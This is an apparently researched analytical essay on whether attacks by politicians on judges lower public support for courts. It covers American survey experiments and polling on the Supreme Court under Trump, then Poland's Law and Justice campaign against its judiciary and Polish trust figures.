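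In June 2019, Huang surveyed 1,259 people who had registered with a survey company as Republicans. Some read that the Bush appointee had made the ruling and some that the Clinton appointee had. A third group read the same legal arguments as claims by the people suing the government, with no mention of any ruling. Huang then asked whether the cancellation was probably lawful. He analysed opponents of DACA separately from everyone else:

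| Views on DACA | What they read | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Ruling by Bush appointee | 8.7% | 61.3% | 30.0% |
| Opponents | Ruling by Clinton appointee | 6.6% | 70.9% | 22.5% |
| Opponents | No ruling | 3.1% | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Everyone else | Ruling by Bush appointee | 46.3% | 13.1% | 40.6% |
| Everyone else | Ruling by Clinton appointee | 29.0% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
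| Everyone else | No ruling | 28.3% | 29.1% | 42.5% |

Among Republicans who did not oppose DACA, the Bush appointee's ruling raised the share who thought the cancellation was unlawful by 18 percentage points. Those who heard about the Clinton appointee's ruling answered almost the same as those who heard of no ruling. Huang points out that this average could also be misleading, because some people may have believed the Clinton appointee while others reacted against the ruling.

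Most opponents of DACA still thought its cancellation was lawful whichever judge they read about, but the Bush appointee persuaded more of them to doubt it than the other judge did. The difference was 9.6 points, and one that large would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

Republicans may have trusted the Bush appointee as one of their own, or they may have reasoned that a judge with no partisan motive to rule against Trump must have had good legal grounds. Huang compares the second possibility to a child who asks the more lenient parent for chocolate and is still told no. That explanation reflects better on the public, because it means people drew a sensible inference from accurate information, but Huang's experiment can't show which explanation is right.

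Huang's experiment also cannot show whether a label like "Clinton judge" does harm, because no group read about a ruling by "a federal judge" with no president named. The difference in responses to the Clinton and Bush appointees could mean that the Clinton label reduced a ruling's credibility or that the Bush label increased it. The participants were all Republicans, and 62 percent were over sixty. Huang measured belief in a ruling, so people who disbelieved the judge may still have wanted the government to obey the ruling.

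The labels are hard to avoid because news organisations routinely mention which president appointed a judge. Trump's phrase gave a hostile meaning to a fact readers already knew.

### Rhetoric about the 2020 election

In September 2020, Trump said that Democrats were planning fraud with mailed ballots, that the dispute would reach the Supreme Court, and that "you're going to need nine justices up there". He presented the Court as a likely ally. Four days later he nominated Amy Coney Barrett to replace Ginsburg, who had died that month, and the Senate confirmed Barrett eight days before the election.

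Bartels and Kramon (2025), in *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, followed the public's reaction with four national surveys of about 1,000 people each. They asked whether a candidate should accept a Supreme Court ruling on the election "even if he loses", and randomly named either Trump or Biden. Over 90 percent of people in both parties consistently thought that the other side's candidate should accept. Answers about people's own candidate changed quickly:

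| Survey dates | Latest major event | Democrats who said Biden should accept | Republicans who said Trump should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9–19 | Trump nominates Barrett | 69% | 76% |
| October 27–November 2 | Senate confirms Barrett | 62% | 86% |
| November 9–14 | News networks call the election for Biden | 48% | Slightly below 86% |
| December 18–29 | Court dismisses a Texas suit to overturn the result | 73% | 76% |

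In November, only 38 percent of Democrats who identified strongly with their party thought Biden should accept a defeat in court. Bartels and Kramon argue that Trump's rhetoric and Barrett's appointment had made Democrats expect an unfair decision, and that a ruling for Trump could have caused a legitimacy crisis.

The surveys are better evidence for the warning about a crisis than for the link to Trump's rhetoric. Bartels and Kramon randomised only the candidate's name, so that link rests on timing, which is weak evidence here. Their first survey began more than two weeks after his remarks, so they had no measurement from before them. The largest fall, from 62 to 48 percent, came after the networks had declared Biden the winner. By then Democrats were being asked whether a man who had won should give up the presidency. Many would have said no whatever Trump had said in September, and Bartels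 and Kramon acknowledge this possibility.

The recovery in December is more informative. After the Court unanimously rejected the Texas suit, Democrats' willingness to accept its rulings was 25 points higher than in October. The researchers had slightly changed the wording of the question by then, but that alone can't explain so large a rise. A court that rules against the president who appointed three of its members can apparently repair much of the damage among his opponents.

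The Court may lose support among Trump's supporters. The day after the ruling, Trump tweeted that the Court had "really let us down". Republican acceptance then fell to 76 percent, and about a third of strong Republicans thought that Trump should not accept the Court's decisions. The survey cannot separate the effect of Trump's attack from the effect of losing the case.

These changes did not last. In January and April 2021, large majorities in both parties supported the Court's power to decide election disputes, with only a modest gap between them. Gibson also found that the Court's diffuse support was about the same in December 2020 as in June. But a court needs people to accept a ruling when it is issued, and high diffuse support in June and December may do little to secure that acceptance in November.

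### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent American experiments suggest that messages have less effect once opinions about Trump have hardened. In a study of Republicans and independents in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, neither Trump's messages nor his federal prosecutor's did much to change opinion of the criminal case against him. Dolan (2025), in *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact*, reports only modest effects. For example, legal arguments lowered support for Trump among people who were already sceptical of him. Prosecutors are not judges, and people may expect them to take sides. Still, Americans had heard about this case for years, as they have about Trump's quarrels with judges.

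Davis and Hitt tested whether respect for the rule of law could make people accept Supreme Court decisions that make democracy harder to practise. The effect depended on whether the ruling helped their own side. They also found in surveys that people who value the rule of law in the abstract give the Court more diffuse support, while people who object to recent presidential overreach give it less. Appeals to the rule of law may therefore be a weaker defence against attacks on judges than positivity theory implies.

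Unlike in 2016, Republicans now support the Supreme Court more than Democrats do. If Trump's supporters still follow him and his opponents still react against him, an attack by him on the Court today would narrow this gap, mainly by lowering support among Republicans. Attacks on lower-court judges could have a different effect, since Republicans may not extend their loyalty to those judges.

### Can justices answer back?

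Roberts's reply to Trump in 2018 was unusually direct, but justices often defend the Court in public. Together they made about 144 public appearances a year in the Court's terms from 2014 to 2019, in settings from law schools to late-night television. They commonly say that the Court decides by law and stays out of politics. Barrett, for example, has said that its members are not "a bunch of partisan hacks".

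Williams and Christiani tested this kind of message in March 2022 with 1,351 Americans. One group read a news article in which Justice Elena Kagan, described as liberal, explained that the Court is a legal body. Another group read the same article with Barrett, described as conservative, in her place. Both articles showed the justice in her robes. A control group read no article. Participants then rated how well "political" and "legal" described the Court and answered questions about its legitimacy.

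On average, people who read either article saw the Court as less political, more guided by law and more legitimate than the control group did. Liberals responded more strongly to the Kagan article, which lowered their belief that the Court is political by 0.82 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.48 for the Barrett article. Only the Kagan article raised the Court's legitimacy among liberals. Conservatives responded to both about equally. Women who said that being a woman was important to them responded more strongly when the justice shared their ideology.

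Barrett persuaded liberals that the Court was somewhat less political, but their support for it did not rise. This result fits poorly with Nelson and Gibson's account of politicized judging. Liberals in 2022 may have cared more about the substance of the Court's decisions than about how it reached them.

Two earlier studies that Williams and Christiani review had similar results. Strother and Glennon (2021) found in several experiments that remarks of this kind by Roberts made the Court seem more legitimate, but not to people who disagreed with its decision. Krewson (2019) found that remarks by the liberal Sonia Sotomayor and the conservative Samuel Alito increased loyalty to the Court, though the evidence for an effect on legitimacy was less consistent. If this pattern is general, justices can strengthen support among neutral or sympathetic people but will struggle to win back people angered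 by their rulings.

Because the control group read nothing, some of the gains may also have come from a photograph of a justice in robes, as positivity theory predicts, rather than from what the justices said. Two of the five legitimacy questions asked whether people trust the Court to make good decisions, which is close to asking whether they approve of its work. The main results cover only people who passed at least one attention check. Williams and Christiani gave these checks before the article, so excluding inattentive people did not bias the comparison, but a real audience pays less attention.

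Nobody in the experiment had just read an attack, so it tested reassurance rather than rebuttal. A direct test of rebuttal would compare four groups: people who read an attack, a justice's defence, both, or neither. If support for the Court was about as high among those who read both as among those who read neither, the defence would have undone the damage. It might well do less than that, because a president's admirers could side with him against the justice, and a justice who argues with a president may look more like a politician than one who calmly explains how the Court works.

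## American opinion of the Supreme Court during Trump's second term

Since January 2025, Trump and his officials have attacked judges repeatedly, in the kind of long campaign that Köker and colleagues describe, whereas most experiments test a single message. Several pollsters have tracked opinion of the Supreme Court over the same period. Republicans' approval of the Court has fallen, as would be expected if they follow Trump's cues, but the rulings he was attacking may also have caused some of the fall.

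### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, James Boasberg, a federal trial judge in Washington, ordered the government not to transfer a group of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. Trump called for his impeachment. Chief Justice Roberts replied that impeachment "is not an appropriate response to disagreement concerning a judicial decision", as WBUR's *Why conservative judges think Trump has gone too far* (2026) recounts. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "partisan activists" on the bench and said that Democratic presidents had appointed nearly all of the judges who were blocking Trump's policies. But Karin Immergut, who later stopped Trump from sending the National Guard to Portland, Oregon, was a Trump appointee. Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff, responded to her ruling by accusing trial judges of a "legal insurrection".

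On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies gave Trump no authority to impose his global tariffs. Trump responded by attacking the justices personally, saying he was "absolutely ashamed" of some of them "for not having the courage to do what's right for our country". Vice President JD Vance called the ruling lawless. Trump also called Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, two of his own appointees, "an embarrassment to their families", according to Stohr in *Trump's attacks fuel Supreme Court's sinking public approval*.

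That spring, Roberts told an audience at Rice University that judges' opinions are open to criticism but that "personally directed hostility is dangerous, and it's got to stop". The hostility continued after the Court rejected Trump's restrictions on birthright citizenship on June 30 and his new rule on mail-in voting in mid-September. Trump then complained in a long social media post that the justices were "not the people I interviewed" for the job (Lotz, 2026, *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less*). That summer, the Court also let Trump tighten asylum rules, fire members of the Federal Trade Commission and build a White House ballroom.

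### The fall in Republican approval

Every two or three months, Marquette University's law school asks about 1,000 American adults whether they approve of how the Supreme Court is handling its job. This is a measure of specific support. Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, gives the percentages who approved:

| Interviews | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All adults |
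|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27–February 6, 2025 | 84 | 46 | 19 | 51 |
| March 17–27, 2025 | 79 | 45 | 31 | 54 |
| May 5–15, 2025 | 78 | 43 | 31 | 53 |
| July 7–16, 2025 | 81 | 45 | 18 | 49 |
| September 15–24, 2025 | 81 | 43 | 19 | 50 |
| November 5–12, 2025 | 74 | 33 | 17 | 44 |
| January 21–28, 2026 | 78 | 26 | 17 | 44 |
| April 8–16, 2026 | 70 | 29 | 19 | 42 |
| May 20–26, 2026 | 76 | 39 | 20 | 46 |
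| July 22–29, 2026 | 74 | 35 | 22 | 47 |
| September 2–9, 2026 | 71 | 36 | 19 | 43 |

Republican approval of the Court fell by eight points between the January and April surveys of 2026, a period that included the tariff ruling and Trump's response. If Republican opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large about once in sixty pairs of surveys. This estimate requires the number of Republicans in each survey. The April survey interviewed 982 adults, and its overall approval is an average of the three party figures, weighted by party size. The published percentages therefore imply that about 42 percent of the sample, or roughly 410 people, were Republicans. If the January survey reached about as many, the difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, including an allowance for the way Marquette weights its sample.

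The fall therefore exceeds sampling error, but the same calculation for other pairs of surveys makes it look less dramatic:

| Surveys compared | Change in Republican approval | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | −8 | ±6.5 |
| April to May 2026 | +6 | ±6.5 |
| Average of the last two surveys before the ruling to average of the four after it | −3 | ±4 |
| February 2025 to September 2026 | −13 | ±6 |

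Most of the loss had disappeared by late May. Taken together, the four surveys after the ruling are only about three points below the two before it, a difference that could be due to chance. Republican approval had also dropped seven points between September and November 2025, more than three months before the tariff ruling. The evidence is much stronger for a slow decline over the whole period than for a sudden and lasting drop after February 20.

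Trump's September post can't have affected any of these figures, because Marquette finished its interviews several days before he wrote it.

Democrats briefly moved in the opposite direction. Their approval of the Court rose from 19 to 31 percent in March 2025, the month Trump called for Boasberg's impeachment and Roberts rebuked him. That rise is nearly four times its standard error. It looks like the backlash that Armaly found among people who disliked Trump, although Democrats may just have hoped the Court would restrain him. The gain had disappeared by July.

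### Separating the ruling from the attack

Trump attacked the justices so soon after the tariff ruling that no pollster could have measured opinion in between. Republicans who were angry with the Court in April may have been upset about losing the tariffs, following Trump's lead, or both.

There is a reasonable case for blaming Trump for the decline in Republicans' opinion of the Court. Stohr notes that the Court spent that term advancing old Republican goals by strengthening presidential power and gun rights, removing limits on campaign spending and weakening the Voting Rights Act. If people judged the Court by its overall record, Republicans should have been pleased with it. John Malcolm, a lawyer at a conservative foundation, told Stohr that he blamed Trump for the decline because many people will think badly of a court that Trump and his allies denounce. Stohr treats this explanation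 as established, but the article's only evidence besides Malcolm's opinion is the timing of the decline, which the ruling could explain equally well.

The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found in April that two-thirds of Americans favoured the tariff ruling, but 61 percent of Republicans opposed it. Among Republicans who approved of Trump's handling of tariffs, 79 percent opposed the ruling, compared with 16 percent of those who disapproved. This suggests that many Republicans disliked the ruling because they wanted the tariffs, and would have disliked it even if Trump had stayed silent. However, many of them may have come to favour tariffs because Trump did, in which case he influenced their reaction long before his insults.

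Seventy percent of Republicans who had heard a lot about the ruling opposed it, compared with 56 percent of those who had heard little or nothing. This difference does not separate the two causes either, because anyone who followed the story would have come across Trump's response, and people who follow political news closely tend to be stronger partisans.

The events of June offer a rough second test. In the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 40 percent of Republicans favoured the birthright citizenship ruling, about the same as the 39 percent who favoured the tariff ruling. Trump again criticised the justices who had voted against him. Yet Republican approval of the Court fell by only two points between May and July. The actual drop could have been larger, given the margin of error, and the Court had also pleased Republicans in June, for instance by letting states bar transgender athletes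 from women's sports, which 80 percent of them favoured. Still, the June rulings provide no sign that Republican approval regularly falls by eight points when Trump loses a case and then attacks the justices.

An experiment could separate the effect of Trump's attacks from the effect of his defeats in court by telling all participants about a defeat but showing only some of them his response. Comparing the rulings he attacked with those he ignored would not separate the two effects, because he probably attacks the rulings that matter most to his supporters.

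### Why Trump's admirers like the Court more

In July 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found that 82 percent of Republicans who approved of Trump also approved of the Court, compared with 43 percent of Republicans who disapproved of him. If Republicans simply copied Trump's low opinion of the Court, his admirers would be less likely to approve of it than his Republican critics.

The attacks may still have lowered approval of the Court among Trump's admirers. Their approval may have started very high, since he had appointed three of the justices and the Court had a conservative majority. If, for example, the attacks lowered their approval from 92 percent to 82 percent while approval among his Republican critics stayed at 43 percent, a survey taken afterwards would have produced exactly Marquette's figures.

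The gap suggests that the decline could have happened even if nobody took Trump's attacks seriously. Many Republicans may see the president and the Court as parts of the same conservative government, and lose faith in both together. The figures of 82 percent for Republicans who approved of Trump and 43 percent for those who didn't average out to the Republican total of 74 percent only if about four-fifths of Republicans approved of him. If nine-tenths had approved, and each group had felt the same about the Court, the total would have been 78 percent. A ten-point drop in Trump's approval among Republicans could therefore accompany a four-point drop in the Court's.

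Trump has become less popular. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) report in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that only 30 percent of Americans approved of him by early October 2026. But his unpopularity probably does not account for the whole decline. Even if every Republican had approved of him in July, the same calculation would put their approval of the Court at 82 percent, compared with the 84 percent that Marquette measured in early 2025. Some of his supporters have probably cooled toward the Court too, although a two-point difference could be chance.

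In July, 63 percent of Republicans wrongly thought that the Court had rarely or never ruled for the Trump administration. Of these, 74 percent approved of the Court, the same share as among Republicans who thought it often ruled for him. If Republicans were punishing the Court for defying Trump, the first group should have approved of it less. However, opposite reactions may be cancelling out, because Republicans who dislike Trump may hold rulings in his favour against the Court.

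Between May and July, the share of Americans who thought politics rather than law mainly motivates the justices rose from 52 to 58 percent. Nelson and Gibson's account of politicized judging implies that this belief should be especially damaging, yet overall approval of the Court went from 46 to 47 percent. The belief rose by seven points among both Republicans and Democrats. Few Democrats are likely to have learned it from Trump, so the rulings at the end of the term are a more likely cause.

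### Gallup's record low and the Democrats' long fall

Other pollsters found different levels of support in the same month. Gallup found that only 33 percent of the people it interviewed from July 1 to 19, 2026, approved of the Court. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was by a significant margin the lowest figure in 26 years of polling. Marquette's figure was 47 percent, and Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) found that 45 percent had a favourable opinion.

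Gallup and Marquette ask almost the same question, so the wording can't explain the 14-point gap between their results. Much of the gap existed before the attacks on the Court in 2026. A year earlier, Marquette found 49 percent approval, while Gallup (2026) lists 39 percent for July 2025. Comparing each pollster with its own earlier results is therefore safer. Over the year, approval fell by six points in Gallup's polls and by two in Marquette's, and favourable opinion fell by three in Pew's between August 2025 and July 2026.

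The pollsters disagree most about Republicans. In Gallup's polls, Republican approval of the Court rose from 75 percent in July 2025 to 79 percent in September 2025, then fell to 58 percent in July 2026. Marquette found a smaller fall, from 81 to 74 percent. Gallup began interviewing the day after the birthright citizenship ruling and Marquette started three weeks later, so Gallup may have caught Republicans at their angriest. If so, approval should have recovered somewhat by September 2026, but overall approval in Gallup's poll that month was still only 34 percent. Pollsters also differ in how they classify independents who lean toward a party, which can change who counts as a Republican.

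Even after that fall, Republicans were more satisfied with the Court than they had been before *Dobbs*. In September 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats approved of it, according to Gallup figures reported by Mahoning Matters. By July 2025, the figures were 75 and 11 percent. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones told The Washington Times (2025) that Republicans' approval had surged after *Dobbs* while Democrats' had plummeted. Davis and Hitt found no such rise in Republicans' diffuse support that summer. Republicans seem to have liked what the Court had done without becoming more committed to protecting it, so some of their approval may have been easy to lose when it ruled against them.

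Gallup also asks how much people trust the judicial branch, headed by the Supreme Court. In September 2022, three months after *Dobbs*, fewer than half of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in it, for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1972. Democrats account for most of the decline. Lotz reports that the share of Democrats who trusted the judicial branch fell from 58 percent in 2020 to 23 percent in September 2026. Trust among independents fell by about 20 points, to 42 percent.

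The attacks of 2025 and 2026 cannot be the main cause of the fall in Democrats' trust, because nearly all of it came earlier. The figures in Gallup (2025) imply that only 25 percent of Democrats trusted the judicial branch in 2022, when Trump was out of office. That share was 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in both 2025 and 2026. Among Republicans, trust was still 81 percent in September 2025, after months of attacks on trial judges.

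*Dobbs* is a likely cause of much of the Court's loss of support among Democrats, but not all of it. In Marquette's surveys, overall approval was already falling before the ruling, from 66 percent in September 2020 to 60 percent in July 2021 and 49 percent two months later. It recovered to 54 percent by March 2022, then dropped to 44 percent in May, after the draft of *Dobbs* leaked, and to 38 percent in July, after the Court issued the ruling. The timing of the last two drops points to *Dobbs*, but the evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence against Trump. Democratic leaders denounced the ruling, so the effect of the defeat on Democrats is hard to separate from the effect of their leaders' criticism.

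Some of the decline may reflect a broader loss of confidence in institutions. An average of 27 percent of Americans have high confidence in each of 14 major national institutions, one point above the record low, according to Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026). People who are losing confidence in institutions generally would probably think less of the Court whatever Trump said about it.

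Conway also reports opinion on changing the Court, which comes closer to measuring diffuse support than approval or trust does. In September 2026, 79 percent of Americans favoured limiting how long justices serve, and 53 percent favoured adding justices. People can support term limits without wanting a weaker Court, but adding seats would let a president and Senate change its majority at once. The politicians pressing for new seats are Democrats, including Pete Buttigieg and Kamala Harris. The Court therefore faces attacks from a Republican president and proposals to curb it from Democrats, whose supporters lost trust in it years ago.

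### How few people follow the Court

Many Americans may have missed the attacks. In Marquette's April survey, 35 percent had heard or read a lot about the tariff ruling, 52 percent a little and 13 percent nothing. By comparison, 76 percent had heard a lot about the war with Iran. Only 26 percent had heard a lot about the Supreme Court in the previous month. Among people who follow politics most of the time, 54 percent had heard a lot about the tariff ruling, compared with 19 percent of everyone else.

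These figures limit how much effect a single attack could have had. The survey's results imply that about 36 percent of Republicans had heard a lot about the ruling. If only those people had changed their minds, approval among them would have had to drop by about 22 points to lower overall Republican approval by eight. A drop that large is possible, but more likely some people who had heard only a little also reacted, or the true fall was smaller than eight points.

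The public knows even less about individual justices. In July, 41 to 69 percent of Americans, depending on the justice, had not heard enough to have an opinion, and 60 percent were unfamiliar with Roberts. An insult to Gorsuch therefore means little to many listeners, unless they take it as a complaint about the whole Court. People who know this little may rely more on cues from elites, though only when they hear them.

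The Court's decisions were more popular than the Court itself. In a July Marquette poll, majorities favoured 11 of the 13 rulings it asked about from the term that had just ended, including those against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, told Stohr that the public is neither well informed about the Court nor intensely focused on it. People may be judging the Court by its reputation, or by one or two rulings they remember, rather than by its work over a term.

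### Threats and fear among judges

A leader's attacks can harm courts even if average opinion does not change. The U.S. Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, counted 564 reported threats against them in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 470,000 American adults. An attack could double the number of threats while changing too few people's views for an opinion poll to detect.

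Bright Line Watch's *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026) notes that the count of threats has been above 500 a year since 2023. Threats were therefore already common before Trump returned to office, and the count does not prove that his attacks increased the danger. It also misses some intimidation that judges take very seriously. People have sent anonymous pizza deliveries to judges' homes, which show the judges that a stranger knows where they live. The deliveries are often in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of Judge Esther Salas. A man posing as a delivery driver murdered Anderl in 2020 while hunting for Salas.

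Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, and a project at UCLA's law school surveyed federal judges between February 19 and March 6, 2026. They asked what consequences the judges feared if they ruled against the federal government. Forty-seven percent were concerned about harassment, online or in person, and 7 percent about violence.

Only 21 judges took part in the survey, and some probably skipped this question, since 47 and 7 percent correspond to seven judges and one judge out of fifteen. Even if the participants were a random sample, seven out of fifteen would mean that the true share among all federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 75 percent. But the sample was not random. Two-thirds of the participants were senior judges, who have partly stepped back from full-time work, and judges who were worried about the administration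 may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that some experienced judges fear harassment, but gives little idea of how many.

Longer interviews point in the same direction. The Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) draws on interviews with 34 federal judges appointed by presidents of both parties and examines the four dangers Roberts listed in his 2024 report. It accepts that criticism of rulings can be vital to public debate but concludes that recent attacks are "profoundly eroding the rule of law". Interviews can explain how threats affect a judge's life and work in a way that surveys cannot, but they are less useful for measuring how common the fear is or how much of it comes from politicians' words.

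Intimidation of judges matters most to the public if it changes how they decide cases. In the Bright Line Watch survey, 28 percent of the judges, lawyers and law professors thought that fear of threats or reprisals from the executive branch influenced lower-court judges at least moderately, and 31 percent thought so of Supreme Court justices, though these are opinions about other people's motives. Many lower-court judges have continued to rule against the administration in blunt terms. In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, threatened to hold the acting head of the immigration enforcement agency in contempt. Such rulings show that intimidation has not silenced the courts, but if a judge quietly chose a narrower order out of fear, there would be no public record of it.

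Pressure on lawyers can also keep cases from reaching a judge, and public support for judges does not help people who cannot find a lawyer to challenge the government. Early in his second term, Trump signed executive orders against several large law firms, and others made deals with the administration to avoid similar orders. Among the 113 prominent lawyers in the survey, 18 percent said that fear of the government had affected their firm's choice of clients somewhat or very often under Trump, compared with 2 percent under Joe Biden. These lawyers were responding to government action as well as to rhetoric.

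## Poland's campaign against its judges, 2015 to 2026

Politicians from Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative party that governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, attacked judges while the party's laws brought the courts under political control. An American president can insult judges but needs Congress to change how the courts work, whereas PiS could use its parliamentary majority to do so. The effect of the verbal attacks is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the laws. Poles' opinion of judges was almost exactly the same in 2026 as in 2012, but the share who rated their courts as independent fell by half between 2017 and 2025.

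### How PiS took control of the courts

PiS started with the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2015, the outgoing majority had elected five judges to the Tribunal, including two for seats that the next parliament should have filled. President Andrzej Duda, who had won office that year as the PiS candidate, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new PiS majority elected five others. According to *Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU* (Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues, 2023), PiS then changed the Tribunal's rules. It raised the number of judges who had to sit on a case, so that the Tribunal could not work without the party's appointees. It also required a two-thirds majority to strike down a law and let parliament dismiss judges by majority vote. Once PiS appointees controlled the Tribunal, its rulings began to follow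 the government's justifications for its bills, according to ruleoflaw.pl's *Attack on judiciary in Poland was planned and successful*.

PiS then turned to the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Other judges used to choose the council's 15 judicial members, but a PiS bill proposed giving that choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. After large demonstrations in July 2017, Duda vetoed this bill and another on the Supreme Court, but he signed revised versions in December. He did not veto a third law, which let the justice minister replace the heads of ordinary courts.

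The new Supreme Court law created a Disciplinary Chamber that could punish or remove judges for "political activity". In late 2019, PiS added what critics called the "muzzle law", which forbade judges to criticise the changes or question whether other judges held their posts lawfully.

Each step made the next one safer, because a friendly Tribunal was unlikely to strike down the law on the judicial council, the council could nominate friendly judges to the Disciplinary Chamber, and the chamber could punish judges who objected. This was a clear but incomplete case of judicial capture. *Civil Society Organizations for and with the Courts and Judges* (Bojarski, 2021) describes a large group of judges who were still resisting more than five years later, with help from civil society groups.

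### The party's reasons

PiS said that it wanted to make the courts work better, stop judges from behaving as an unaccountable "caste" and remove "post-communist" judges (Notes from Poland, 2023). Brussels Signal's *57 per cent of Poles distrust Tusk's policies on the judiciary* gives a fuller account of the party's case. Poland did not purge its judges when communism ended in 1989, and many people were angry that the courts then failed to hold former officials to account for martial law and other crimes. PiS also argued that politicians help to choose judges in Germany and Spain, and that EU treaties let each country organise its own courts.

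Some of this was true. The communist party had controlled the courts, and in 1981 six judges in Gdańsk admitted that their court's president had told them how to decide particular cases. But about a thousand of Poland's roughly three thousand judges had joined Solidarity, the trade union that opposed the regime. By 2015, hardly any judge under fifty could have been a judge under communism.

The complaint about slow courts was also fair, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish watchdog, found that none of the changes aimed to shorten proceedings. By 2023, courts were working more slowly than before PiS took office. Confederation, a party to the right of PiS, made the same criticism. The comparison with Germany and Spain covers only one appointment procedure and leaves out the muzzle law, the replacement of court presidents and the irregular appointments to the Tribunal.

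### Billboards, speeches and online smears

On September 8, 2017, six weeks after Duda's vetoes, billboards about judges began to appear across Poland. They were part of a campaign called "Fair Courts", which also used television, websites and social media. One slogan read "Let nothing change. Are you sure this is what you want?" Other billboards called judges an "extraordinary caste". A senior judge had used this phrase about her own profession at a congress in 2016, so the campaign could present the insult as something judges had admitted about themselves.

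The Polish National Foundation ran the campaign. Seventeen state-controlled companies, including the oil company Orlen, the insurer PZU and the bank PKO BP, had set it up in 2016, mainly to promote Poland's reputation. They had given it 97.5 million złoty, according to 4liberty.eu. TVN24's *The National Electoral Commission will not investigate the billboard campaign* put the campaign's budget at 19 million złoty, then about €4.5 million, and reported that a firm founded by former associates of Prime Minister Beata Szydło carried it out. The foundation said it was informing people in Poland and abroad about the need for reform. The opposition called it party propaganda paid for by state companies. The judicial council, which PiS did not yet control, also objected to the campaign's claims about judges, according to TVN24's *The Polish National Foundation to launch its "Fair Courts" campaign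 abroad*.

The dispute over the money has reached prosecutors. In July 2026, anti-corruption officers detained two former members of the foundation's board. Prosecutors charged one of them but did not disclose the charges, according to Polskie Radio's *Former Polish National Foundation executive charged in 'Fair Courts' investigation* (2026). Prosecutors estimate that the foundation lost at least 8.43 million złoty.

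The campaign went beyond billboards. The Helsinki Foundation accused the governing majority and public media of orchestrating smear campaigns against judges. In August 2019, the news website Onet reported that Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister, had secretly encouraged a woman who was spreading damaging claims about judges' private lives. One target was Krystian Markiewicz, the head of Iustitia, the largest association of judges. Piebiak resigned the next day but denied wrongdoing. Anonymous smears can't work as elite cues, because nobody knows which politician is behind them. They are better suited to frightening judges, and once exposed they may harm the government more than its targets.

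In his campaign for re-election, at the turn of 2019 and 2020, Duda said that judges "pretend to be fair and honest" and that they, not the government, were spoiling the justice system, as Wójcik reports for the news site OKO.press. He promised a "clean country" through strict discipline of judges. These speeches treated the whole profession as corrupt while the muzzle law was making it risky for judges to respond.

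### Trust in the courts from 2005 to 2026

Poles distrusted their courts long before the billboard campaign. The criminologist Matczak (2017) lists several explanations. After 1989, caseloads rose suddenly and proceedings became very long. Many people disliked that sentences were lighter than under communism. Courts also did little to explain themselves to journalists, while the police hired press officers and improved their image. People she interviewed for her doctorate saw justice as a privilege of the rich, a view they connected with the unequal privatisation of the 1990s.

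No pollster has asked the same question about courts throughout the period, so the table shows each series separately. CBOS, the state research agency, asks whether the justice system works well or badly, and separately about people's general attitude to judges. *Społeczna ocena wymiaru sprawiedliwości* (Feliksiak and Kujawski, 2026) reports both. CBOS also asks about trust in a list of institutions, and *Public trust* (Kujawski, 2026) gives the results. The figures from IBRiS, a private pollster, come from Notes from Poland (2025). Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, asks about the independence of courts and judges, and Trading Economics' *Perceived independence of the justice system* lists the share who call it very or fairly good. All figures are percentages.

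| Pollster and subject | Date | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOS, working of the justice system | October 2005 | 22 | 69 |
| CBOS, working of the justice system | April 2007 | 46 | 41 |
| CBOS, working of the justice system | December 2012 | 28 | 61 |
| CBOS, working of the justice system | February 2017 | 36 | 51 |
| CBOS, working of the justice system | June 2022 | 28 | 55 |
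| CBOS, working of the justice system | June 2026 | 26 | 61 |
| CBOS, attitude to judges | 2012 | 19 | 23 |
| CBOS, attitude to judges | 2017 | 22 | 24 |
| CBOS, attitude to judges | 2026 | 19 | 23 |
| CBOS, trust in courts | February 2026 | 37 | 51 |
| IBRiS, trust in courts | 2023 | 38 | 41 |
| IBRiS, trust in courts | 2024 | 42 | 44 |
| IBRiS, trust in courts | 2025 | 36 | 57 |
| Eurobarometer, independence | 2017 | 50 | – |
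| Eurobarometer, independence | 2023 | 23 | – |
| Eurobarometer, independence | 2025 | 24 | – |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2026, CBOS found that 61 percent of Poles were unhappy with the justice system, 51 percent distrusted the courts and 23 percent had a negative attitude to judges. Comparing the lowest such figure from before 2015 with the highest from afterwards could suggest a collapse in trust that never happened.

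How much opinion of the justice system has worsened also depends on the starting year. It has clearly worsened since 2017 but barely changed since 2012, three years before PiS returned to power, although the share with a very bad opinion has grown from 13 to 22 percent over that longer period. Favourable ratings outnumbered unfavourable ones only in April 2007, when PiS was leading its first government. In 2020, CBOS switched from in-person interviews to a mix of in-person, telephone and online interviews, which may account for some of the difference between 2017 and 2022.

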